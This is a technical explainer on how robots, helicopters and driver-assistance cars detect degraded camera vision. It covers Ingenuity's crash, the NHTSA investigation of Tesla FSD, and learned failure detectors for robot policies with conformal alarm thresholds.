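The Mars helicopter Ingenuity survived wrong time stamps on its sixth flight, but it later had trouble navigating even though its camera had no defect. Its navigation software tracked ground features, and engineers had designed it for five flights over flat, pebbly terrain. By January 2024 the helicopter had reached steep sand ripples with few stones. On flight 70 the navigation was "starting to struggle", its team lead told SpaceNews, though its performance was still within the range of earlier flights. On flight 71 the trouble triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five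 times the speed it was designed for, apparently without damage.

Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to let the team get its bearings. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began its descent after 19 seconds. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and communications had stopped. Photographs indicate that it landed at high horizontal speed. It most likely hit the slope of a ripple and tipped so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped about a third of the way from the tip.

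The inertial sensor could not fill the gap for long, because its errors accumulate. If the software's estimate of the vertical were off by one degree, the software would count a small part of Mars's gravity as sideways acceleration, about 3.7 × sin 1° = 0.065 metres per second squared. Over the last 12 seconds, this would produce a velocity error of about 0.8 metres per second, already more than the design limit of 0.5.

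On flight 71 the system reacted to its loss of vision, but landing required the same velocity estimate that it had just lost, so recognizing the problem in the air helped little. The operators had better options before the helicopter reached the ripples, when they could still choose the route. The investigators could not rule out that fatigue or unseen damage from flight 71 broke the blades just before touchdown.

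### Measuring how much a camera can see

Contrast is the easiest measure of image degradation to compute. Software can calculate it as the standard deviation of the pixels' brightness. Fog, dust and smoke lower contrast by scattering light into every pixel, which brings the brightness values closer together. But contrast also falls when a working camera faces a white wall, and a low sun can raise it. A bright sun above a dark road gives a large standard deviation even if the pixels around a pedestrian have all reached their maximum value. Measuring contrast separately in each part of the image helps detect this glare, but it doesn't distinguish a white wall from fog.

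Robots that navigate by camera can count tracked features instead. A feature is a small patch that differs from its surroundings in every direction, such as the corner of a stone, so software can find it again in the next image. If each of n features gives an estimate of the robot's movement with an independent error σ, the average of the estimates has an error of σ/√n. A drop from 100 features to 4 makes the error five times as large, and with too few features the software cannot calculate the movement at all.

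A high feature count can still be misleading, because the features may belong to the wrong things. Specks of dirt on the lens stay in the same place in every image, which suggests that the robot is standing still. A helicopter's shadow moves along with it and has the same effect. The long edges of sand ripples reveal movement across the ripples but very little along them, and software can easily mistake one ripple for the next.

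For a car, the most useful quantity is the visual range, the greatest distance at which the camera could still pick out an object. Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background by the same fraction with every metre:

C(d) = C₀ e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast at close range, d is the distance and β describes the density of the fog. If the difference in brightness between the lane markings and the asphalt is half as large at 30 m as at 12 m, contrast halves every 18 m and β is 0.693 / 18 = 0.0385 per metre. Meteorologists often set the limit of visibility at a contrast of 5%, which a black object (C₀ = 1) reaches at 78 m. A detection network that needs 10% could detect the same object only up to 60 m away, and a grey car with a C₀ of 0.5 only up to 42 m, just over half the official visual range.

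The method also relies on daylight and fog of even density. It cannot warn of thicker fog further ahead, and at night the car's own headlights brighten the fog in front of the lens. On a road without markings, the software must measure something else.

The estimator's own uncertainty looks like a ready-made measure, and it does grow when readings stop. It does not grow if the camera keeps delivering poor readings that the software takes for good ones. In the earlier cup example, the prediction had a variance of 4 cm², and poor light raised the camera's variance from 1 to 16 cm². A filter that still assumes 1 cm² uses a gain of 0.8 and computes a variance of 0.8 cm² for its new estimate. The true figure is:

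0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 16 = 10.4 cm²

That is thirteen times the computed value, and worse than ignoring the camera. A residual test would soon expose this error, because the residuals would have a variance of 20 cm² instead of 5 cm². It would not expose an object that the camera failed to detect, because a missing object produces no residual. Detection networks have the same gap, since they give a confidence score to each object they find but none to objects they miss.

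A better test is to check whether the camera can find something that should be visible. If the map shows a road sign 100 m ahead and the sign does not appear in the image, either the view is poor or something is blocking it. A car ahead that disappears from the software's list of detected objects without having turned off the road is similar evidence. These checks produce false alarms when someone has removed the sign or a lorry is hiding it, but they can distinguish a clear view of an empty road from no view.

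### Why the warning must come before the obstacle

Timing matters as much as detection if a human driver has to take over. Take a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared:

reaction distance = 25 × 2.5 = 62.5 m

braking distance = 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 m

stopping distance = 125 m

If fog limits the camera's range to 60 m, a stationary car comes into view 2.4 seconds before impact. A driver alerted at that moment would hit the car at full speed, a tenth of a second before reaching for the brake. The system must therefore warn the driver when visibility drops, before any obstacle comes into view.

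The alarm must also come well in advance. With a range of 60 m, the driver can stop in time only from 15 m/s or less (37.5 m to react and 22.5 m to brake). Slowing from 25 m/s to 15 m/s takes 62.5 m to react and 40 m to brake, so the alarm should sound about 100 m before the point where the range falls to 60 m. This may be feasible for a fog bank, because the camera can often see the bank from outside. Glare can begin within a second as the car rounds a bend, and no earlier image shows it, but software can predict it by calculating the sun's position from the time and comparing it with the road's direction on a map.

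Automatic braking needs less distance. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared as soon as the obstacle comes within 60 m, it hits the obstacle at 5 metres per second instead of 25. At 8 metres per second squared, which a dry road allows, it stops after 39 m. But this requires the software to recognize the obstacle immediately, when its contrast is barely high enough to detect.

### The investigation of Tesla's camera-only system

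Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises it. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced a degradation detection system meant to warn the driver when visibility is poor. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, counts nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare or airborne dust, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. By the calculation above, a driver at motorway speed can do almost nothing after an alert that late. In further crashes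 revealed by Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" need not mean "prevented", and Tesla does not suggest that the update would have made a difference in the other six.

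The nine crashes show that the system can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. There is also no figure for the distance FSD has driven in fog or glare.

NHTSA upgraded the case on the same day in March to an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles. It is examining six more incidents, and its concern now extends to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

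On 2 July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognize at all.

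NHTSA also asks Tesla for the cutoff that triggers an alert, the numbers of correct, false and missed detections, and any change made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, including the detections lost as a result. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away may miss a real warning. The crash reports suggest that some drivers did not know that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

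NHTSA also asks for all supporting material for an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it regards as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only driving. The document's contents are not public.

Tesla had to reply by 12 August or request an extension. The July letter appears to be the latest public document in the case. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Tesla had replied, that there had been a recall or that the case had closed.

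Tesla's public statements about FSD are hard to reconcile. In April 2025 it announced that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD can operate in all conditions, and Tesla has written that it can drive in whiteout conditions. Yet a footnote on Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, so the driver must handle whatever the system cannot. If photon counting means working from the camera sensor's raw values, it may well recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail lost when pixels reach their maximum value or when fog scatters light before it reaches the lens.

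The software is changing quickly. Tesla began releasing version 15 to early users on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which list a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, better speed handling in bad weather, and less strict driver monitoring in the profiles for faster driving. The 25-fold figure covers critical interventions in general, so it does not show how much earlier the car now warns a driver in fog.

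### Smoke and a billboard

On 20 June 2026, an empty driverless Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene even though it carried radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as cameras. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid the scene, which had no traffic cones. The taxi braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote operator. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar event in its records. It recalled the software on all 105 vehicles and released an update on 15 July that is meant to improve the detection of heavy smoke. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports that NHTSA has called failures at emergency scenes a functional insufficiency, the term that ISO 21448 uses.

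A collision in Tallinn on 26 October 2026 is harder to classify because it may have involved both a fault and an insufficiency. A delivery robot made by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, and a bus braked sharply and hit it. Up to nine bus passengers were injured, the city's transport company told ERR News (*Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). Starship's operations head, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed the darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, and the way the pedestrian and car signals lined up from the robot's position. But he also said that a light sensor had not worked properly, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*.

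Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026) reports that Starship's robots had passed this crossing more than 4,000 times. Many of those crossings may have taken place in daylight, which makes the record weaker evidence than it seems. Human supervision also offered little protection because, as Aaviksoo explains in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, staff take over only when necessary and cannot watch several thousand robots constantly. If the software misreads a red light as green, the error itself does not trigger a request for help. Starship has since routed its robots away from the junction while it investigates, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

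### Are cameras enough?

Musk gave two arguments for removing radar in a post that Jalopnik quotes. The first starts from human drivers:

1. People drive with their eyes and brains.
2. Cameras can deliver the information that eyes do, and a neural network can process it as well as a brain.
3. So cameras and a neural network are enough to drive a car.

Musk goes further and concludes that cameras are the only way to a general solution. This does not follow, because the fact that people manage without radar is no reason to think radar is useless.

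The weaker conclusion is plausible, but it depends on whether the car notices poor visibility as well as on image quality. People also crash in fog, so the comparison with them sets a fairly low standard for a machine. Good drivers cope with poor visibility mainly by noticing it and then slowing down, lowering the sun visor or pulling over. A camera-only car needs the same ability, and NHTSA doubts that Tesla's system has it. Defenders of cameras can fairly answer that many people drive too fast in fog, so a car without radar could be safer than those drivers. That would be true only if the car reliably detected poor visibility and slowed to match how far it could see.

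The second argument concerns conflicts between sensors:

1. Radar and cameras sometimes disagree.
2. The software must then choose, and may choose wrongly.
3. Once the cameras are good enough, radar adds more noise than information.
4. So the car drives better without radar.

Older car radars do measure direction poorly, so an echo from a bridge can look like a stationary car in the lane, and needless braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. But removing the radar leaves the camera's errors in place and removes only the disagreement between the two sensors, which is useful evidence of an error. The claim about noise also conflicts with Pei and colleagues' result that even a poor sensor improves an estimate if the filter gives it the right weight. Radar can make the estimate worse only if the software misjudges the radar's errors. This is a serious engineering difficulty, but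 better radar and better models of its errors can reduce it.

Musk may have accepted part of this reply. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports a private message in which Musk wrote that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. If this second-hand report is accurate, the dispute was partly about whether the radars of the time were good enough.

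The case for a second kind of sensor can be set out as follows:

1. Common conditions such as fog, dust and glare can blind all of a car's cameras at once.
2. Radar still works in those conditions.
3. Radar measures what the driver or the software most urgently lacks, the distance and closing speed of the vehicle ahead.
4. The benefit is worth the cost and the extra false alarms.
5. So the car should carry radar.

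The crashes support the first premise, and physics supports the second. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass droplets a few hundredths of a millimetre wide with little loss, and it emits its own signal, so sunlight does not dazzle it. Jalopnik overstates the point by extending it to lidar. Lidar copes well with glare, but its wavelengths are close to those of visible light, so fog scatters them almost as strongly.

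The third premise holds only for some crashes. A radar echo could have revealed a vehicle ahead that FSD had lost, but radar cannot detect the color of a traffic light, so it would not have kept the Tallinn robot off the crossing. A car that has lost sight of the lane markings also cannot keep driving on radar alone. Radar would mainly let it brake for obstacles its cameras miss. Zoox's taxi had radar and still drove into the smoke, so a second sensor does not remove the need to recognize poor visibility.

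The fourth premise is the least certain, because it depends on how many crashes radar would prevent and how many it would cause through needless braking. Tesla may hold unusually good evidence on this, since it switched off the radar in cars that already had it. NHTSA has asked for any reduced-visibility tests from before and after the change, and for comparisons between versions and configurations of the system.

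## Failure detectors for learned robot policies

A Kalman filter predicts each reading before it arrives, so a monitor can compute the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction. A VLA model does not predict the next image, so the monitor has no residual to compute.

Engineers can train a second network to predict the next image, but *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) describes such predictors as resource-intensive and noisy. Most recent detectors instead use the robot's planned movements, its policy network's activations or its camera video, all of which are already available while it runs. These detectors estimate whether the robot will fail its task, whatever the cause, whereas residual tests look for faulty readings. An alarm therefore counts as false if the robot completes the task, even with a faulty camera.

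### Comparing successive plans

Many learned policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Suppose each plan covers ten steps and the robot carries out five before replanning. Steps six to ten of the old plan then cover the same moments as steps one to five of the new one. In familiar situations, these overlapping steps usually match. When they repeatedly differ, the policy is probably switching between incompatible plans.

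Comparing single plans can cause false alarms. A policy that has learned to pass an obstacle on either side may plan to go left and then, a moment later, right. STAC, one of two detectors in a monitor called Sentinel, therefore compares whole batches of plans. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, describe four steps:

1. Each time the policy plans, it generates a batch of possible plans.
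2. The detector measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one over the steps they share.
3. It adds up these distances from the start of the run.
4. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold derived from successful runs.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into movements by removing noise in stages. In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box, which in some runs had unfamiliar dimensions. STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. It detected only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed without erratic movement, for instance by stalling or drifting away.

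The running sum grows with time, and failing runs usually last longer than successful ones, so an alarm may reflect only the length of the run. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that STAC's alarms nearly always came after the average successful run would have ended. A simple timer would catch many such failures. STAC was also slow, taking 1.45 seconds per step with batches of 256 plans.

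VLA-FAIL includes a version that needs less computation because it uses only one plan at a time. It averages the difference between the old and new planned hand positions over the steps both plans cover, then divides by the distance the hand travels in those steps. A 1 cm difference therefore counts for more during a slow insertion than during a sweep across the table. The detector then smooths the score over time, because a single change of plan is normal.

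### Distance from the training data

VLA-FAIL also checks whether the network's activations look like those from its training data. Just before its output, the network holds a list of numbers, called features, for each planned movement. Let f be the features for one movement, μ their average over the training data and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is:

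d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, this becomes (f − μ)² / σ², which has the same form as r²/S in the residual test. The expected value in the residual test is a Kalman filter's prediction for the current moment, whereas μ is an average over all the training data.

The matrix matters because features vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A point two units above average on both has a d² of 4.2. A point two units above average on one and two below on the other is equally far from the average by ordinary distance, but its d² is 80 because features this strongly correlated are rarely so far apart.

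The features also depend on the random numbers from which the model generates its movements. Seligmann and colleagues therefore use the same random numbers every time, so only a change in the input can change the score. They keep a separate average and matrix for each position in the plan and use the largest distance as the score. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either this distance or the disagreement between plans exceeds its threshold. It adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

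It was tested on real robots with two VLA models, π0.5 and X-VLA, in roughly 80 runs per task and model. Each threshold was set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The table gives the results in percent.

| Task | X-VLA: failures detected | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures detected | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52 | 0 | 82 | 14 |
| Drawer | 96 | 7 | 69 | 33 |
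| Kitchen | 100 | 14 | 89 | 12 |
| Stack T | 89 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Mixer | 92 | 17 | 33 | 0 |

The published figures for a sixth task, Cups, are identical for both models, probably because of a copying error, so the table omits them. Some false-alarm rates come from very few runs. The researchers set aside 20 successful runs per task to choose the thresholds, which left about one successful run for measuring the false-alarm rate of X-VLA on Stack T.

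The two scores complement each other. With π0.5 on Blocks, the distance detected 3% of failures and the disagreement between plans detected 82%. On Stack T, the distance detected 53%, the disagreement 35%, and the two together 66%. No detector worked equally well everywhere. STAC detected every failure of X-VLA on Cups and none on the other five tasks. VLA-FAIL can also miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

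### Learning from failures, or from successes alone

A detector can also learn to recognize failure from examples. *SAFE* (2025) presents a small network that reads a VLA model's last-layer features and outputs a failure score. It trains on recorded runs labelled as successes or failures, with no label for when a failure began. The detector is meant to also work on new tasks, where a VLA model fails most often.

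The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every failure above every success gives 1. In simulation, the better of SAFE's two versions averaged 0.78 on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own outputs predicted failure poorly, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62 on the same tasks. On a real Franka arm, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held back three tasks for testing. One version of SAFE again came first, and the other did about as well as the best alternative.

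Collecting examples of failure takes time and can damage the robot. FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' method, needs only successful runs. Its best version trains a network to convert observations from those runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The network maps familiar observations close to the centre of the distribution and unfamiliar ones usually far from it, so the squared distance from the centre is the score. Computing the score takes about 0.04 seconds per step.

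Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. A detector that guesses would score 50%. Balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. Both figures somewhat overstate performance because they average the best of several scores in each setting.

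### A second model as judge

A policy that puts the cup in the wrong place may still produce consistent plans and familiar features. Detecting this failure requires some understanding of the task, so Sentinel adds a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. The model receives the task description, the video so far from the robot's camera, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons about the robot's progress and classifies the run as proceeding correctly or failing.

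Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for the box task. Given a single image, it classified every run as a failure. Given the video, it detected 77% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successful runs. In the tests with mostly calm failures, STAC alone detected 44% of failures. STAC and GPT-4o together detected 93%, but the false alarm rate was seven percentage points higher.

Sentinel was also tested on a real robot that had to push a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC detected eight of the failures and GPT-4o detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. Detecting ten out of ten failures is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 70%.

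GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Agia and colleagues use it only to detect failures that do not need an immediate response. Newer models are more capable, but judging robot video remains error-prone. The scoring model Robometer, for example, could barely distinguish opening the correct drawer from opening the wrong one.

### An early-warning signal in OpenVLA

All these detectors would be more useful if they warned before the failure. Mahato and Ren (2026) tested in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* whether the activations of the VLA model OpenVLA contain such a warning. They ran 100 episodes per condition, using 20 starting states for each of five simulated tasks. Covering part of every camera image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

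The researchers recorded the activations of one layer at every step of each episode. For failed episodes, software marked the moment of failure as the first time the robot dropped the object, handled the wrong one or stopped making progress. If none of these happened, it marked the end of the episode. The researchers then trained a linear probe to recognize the steps shortly before the marked moment.

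In the failed episodes with a covered image, the best probe, which used layer 16, ranked the steps before failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Probes on layers 8 and 10 had AUROCs of 0.952 and 0.801, and the researchers did not examine the other 29 layers. For comparison, they slightly shifted the image at random and measured how much OpenVLA's movements changed. This measure had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

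The high figure is weak evidence that the probe would work as well on new episodes. The training and test runs were separate but had the same tasks, starting states and random seed. If the arm always gets stuck at the same drawer from a given starting state, the probe can score well by recognizing the drawer. It may also have learned how far the task has progressed, since failures tend to come late. A fair test would use starting states and seeds absent from the training runs.

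The researchers also tested the probe, without retraining, on episodes in which they had shifted the camera image sideways or up and down. The AUROC fell to 0.689, which is still better than guessing. This suggests that the probe detects more than the black rectangle, but it may be detecting poor images in general. These episodes also shared their starting states with the training data. Changing the colours caused no failures, so those episodes could not be used to test the probe.

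Even with a score of 0.972, the probe is not a usable alarm. Steps shortly before a failure are rare, so a probe that ranks steps well can still flag many ordinary ones. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of steps with undisturbed images would exceed it, and the probe then gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode. They counted the warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so new runs could produce more. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 such episodes in the main test. But one justified warning per failure would account for only about 0.4 warnings per episode.

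### Conformal thresholds

An alarm threshold set for single steps produces many false alarms because each episode has hundreds of steps. Sentinel, VLA-FAIL, SAFE and FAIL-Detect instead limit the share of successful runs that trigger any alarm. They set the threshold with conformal prediction, which requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

In its simplest form, the method records the highest score in each of n successful runs and sorts these n values. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful runs, it sets the threshold at this position in the list, counted from the lowest value and rounded up:

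(n + 1)(1 − α)

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 20 runs and α = 5%, the position is 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 values. The new run exceeds it only if it ranks above all the others, and the probability of this is 1/21, or 4.8%.

With so few runs, a single unusual success can raise the threshold far above normal scores, which Seligmann and colleagues give as the reason some detectors missed most failures in their tests. With ten runs, as in the chair test, the lowest limit on the false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 1/11, or 9.1%, even with the threshold set at the highest score. The limit also holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration runs. With 20 runs and the threshold again at the highest score,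 there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. Combining two detectors can double the rate, because each has its own false alarms.

SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a threshold that changes during the run, because a score that is normal while the arm grasps may be unusual while it waits. VLA-FAIL keeps a constant threshold because its episodes vary too much in length.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures. Even a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it. Agia and colleagues note that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs too.

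The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that the new run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. A sensor fault breaks this assumption. If someone knocks the camera, even successful runs may get higher scores than before, and the 5% limit no longer applies.

Xu and colleagues tested failure detectors under changed conditions. In simulation, they raised the scene camera by 10 cm during the run, and the original thresholds still worked. On the real robots, they either crumpled the towel and added an unfamiliar spatula or used a towel of a new colour. With the original thresholds, most detectors got worse, and some raised an alarm in almost every run, including successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but nobody can collect such runs for a fault that has not yet happened.

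Some of those false alarms may have been useful. Xu and colleagues observed that successful runs in the changed conditions were often slow or jerky and might reasonably count as failures. The detector can also miss bad behavior if the calibration data include runs that succeeded even though the arm bumped into other objects, because it then treats the bumps as normal.

### How many alarms are real

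The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of episodes, and its detector finds 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. In 1,000 episodes:

failures: 20, of which the detector finds 18

successes: 980, of which 49 trigger a false alarm

real alarms: 18 / (18 + 49) = 27%

Almost three out of four alarms are false, even though the detector appears accurate. Detecting every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 29%, while cutting false alarms to 1% of successful episodes would raise it to 65%.

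Tests of detectors usually contain far more failures than this, because researchers need enough of them to measure how well the detector works. If half the episodes fail, as in SAFE's real-robot data, 95% of the same detector's alarms are real. That share is lower in everyday use, where failures are rarer, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. It falls further as the robot improves, and people may start to ignore the alarms.

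### Attributing a failure to a particular corruption

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what to fix. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, present a method for images that have several things wrong with them at once, such as fog and dim light. For each corruption k, it estimates:

benefit of removing k = failure risk now − failure risk without k

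Measuring directly how much each corruption adds to the risk of failure would mean repeating the same episode with and without it. The method instead estimates this from one image and the instruction. One part of the network encodes the scene and another encodes the corruptions, with a separate block of numbers for each kind. Training pushes a block towards zero when its corruption is absent. To estimate the risk without fog, the software sets the fog block to zero, leaves everything else unchanged and recomputes the risk.

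The training data came from 2,500 simulated episodes for each of two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, with six kinds of corruption, alone and in combination. Recognizing a corruption was much easier than estimating its effect. The method recognized corruptions with over 99% accuracy, and the better general-purpose models exceeded 90%. When several corruptions occurred together, the method's estimates of their effect on OpenVLA were off by 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates of three general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were off by 0.24 to 0.31.

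Removing corruptions one at a time can mislead. When dim light and a shifted viewpoint occur together, correcting only the light would reduce OpenVLA's estimated risk by 0.04, and correcting only the viewpoint would reduce it by 0.19. Correcting both would reduce it by 0.86, close to the measured 0.85. Either corruption alone is enough to cause most of the failures, so most still occur when only one is corrected.

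On a real arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, the method estimated a benefit of 0.96 for restoring the light (measured value 0.96), 0.56 for removing fog (0.56), 0.27 for removing blur (0.24) and 0.03 for removing a distracting object (0.04). GPT-5.6 Sol gave the distracting object, which was harmless, a score of 0.35. The measured values are averages over all 150 episodes, including those used for training, so the close match mainly shows that the method had learned the averages. Another limitation is that the fog and blur were digital effects.

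The method also predicts failure, but mostly by detecting corrupted images. For OpenVLA episodes with corrupted images, its AUROC was about 0.92, but a simple table of average failure rates for each combination of corruptions reached 0.86. With normal images, its AUROC was 0.51 at the start of the episode and rose unevenly to 0.72 at the end, so the method gave no useful early warning.

Sobolewski and colleagues also replaced the general image encoder in their method with internal features from OpenVLA or π0.5, extracted as in *SAFE*, and the estimates became slightly worse. This suggests that a monitor does not need access to the policy's activations, at least for this purpose. The method handles only corruptions labelled in the training data, although a distance measure on the image features often detected unknown kinds, with an average AUROC of 0.88.

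### When the detector depends on the same camera

Every detector in this section gets much or all of its information from the camera that guides the robot, so a common-cause failure is possible. If a faulty situation and a healthy one produce the same inputs, they also produce the same activations, the same plans and the same score. The table lists the disturbances researchers have used to test each detector.

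| Detector | Information it uses | Disturbances in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | planned movements, camera video | objects of unfamiliar size or in unfamiliar positions |
| VLA-FAIL | activations, planned movements | simulated changes including viewpoint and image noise |
| SAFE | activations | unfamiliar tasks |
| FAIL-Detect | camera images, arm position | raised camera, unfamiliar objects |
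| OpenVLA probe | activations | black rectangle, shifted image, changed colours |
| Failure attribution | one image, instruction | dim light, fog, blur, changed viewpoint, table or objects |

None of these tests used a frozen image, and no other published test of such a detector appears to have used one. This is a serious gap, because frozen images caused the most dangerous movements in the experiments by Suh and colleagues. The design of the detectors gives some indication of how they would respond to a frozen image.

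If the camera image freezes, a policy that uses only the image and the instruction receives the same input at every step. VLA-FAIL also uses the same random numbers each time, so the distance it measures from the training data stays at a normal value. If the policy also uses the arm's position, that position soon stops matching the image and the distance may rise, but nobody has measured whether it rises enough to detect the freeze. FAIL-Detect could benefit from the same mismatch, but Xu and colleagues found that its scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

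Comparing plans can completely fail to detect a frozen image. Suppose the image freezes when the hand is 20 cm from the cup, and each plan consists of ten 1 cm movements towards it. After five movements, the old plan's remaining steps put the hand 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 cm from its starting point. The new plan is based on the same image, so it also consists of ten 1 cm movements, and its first five give the same positions. The plans keep agreeing perfectly, even as the hand passes the cup. If the image freezes closer to the cup, the old plan slows down near the end while the new one starts at full speed, and the difference could trigger an alarm.

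A vision-language model that judges progress might do better, because it could mistake a frozen video for a stalled robot and raise an alarm. But the alarm would probably come too late. In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, the robot's commands had lost any useful relation to the correct ones within about 2.5 to 4 seconds, and GPT-4o needed 14 seconds to answer. The failure attribution method cannot recognize a freeze, since it examines one image at a time and a frozen image looks normal. The simple check for repeated frames remains the best defence against an exact freeze.

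Faults that leave the image unchanged are also untested, including the errors in calibration and control speed that sharply reduced success in LIBERO-RIG. No detector that relies on the image can detect these faults before the arm moves. If the arm then overshoots, it may end up away from its planned positions, and the comparison of plans might reveal this.

A monitor that predicts the arm's own motion is better suited to such faults. One called RAPT predicts the next joint or hand positions from earlier positions and commands, so it has a residual. Seligmann and colleagues compared it with VLA-FAIL on four of their real tasks, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This score is higher when a detector finds more failures with fewer false alarms, and its maximum is 1. VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.77 for π0.5, while RAPT averaged 0.85 and 0.71. But these tests included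 no deliberate sensor faults, so they did not measure the main advantage of a monitor that does not use the camera. RAPT can also miss failures caused by a frozen image, because an arm that accurately follows commands based on that image may move just as RAPT predicts.

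## What a robot can safely do after an alarm

Detecting a fault helps only if the robot still has a safe action that does not need the lost channel. Ingenuity's emergency landing on flight 71, for example, depended on the velocity estimate that the helicopter had just lost. An arm whose scene camera fails can still hold its position using its encoders alone. Designers therefore have to work out which safe actions remain after each fault a monitor can detect.

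### Safe states

A safe state is one that the robot can reach from its current state and stay in without unacceptable risk. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no single response is safe for every robot and that the right one also depends on the task.

| Robot | Usual safe state | What it needs to get there | If someone cuts the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | holding still | encoders and motors, or brakes | brakes lock the joints, but the gripper may drop its object |
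| Drone | on the ground | orientation, approximate height, a clear spot | it falls |
| Car in traffic | parked off the road | steering, brakes, a view of the lane and the verge | it rolls to a stop, perhaps in a traffic lane |
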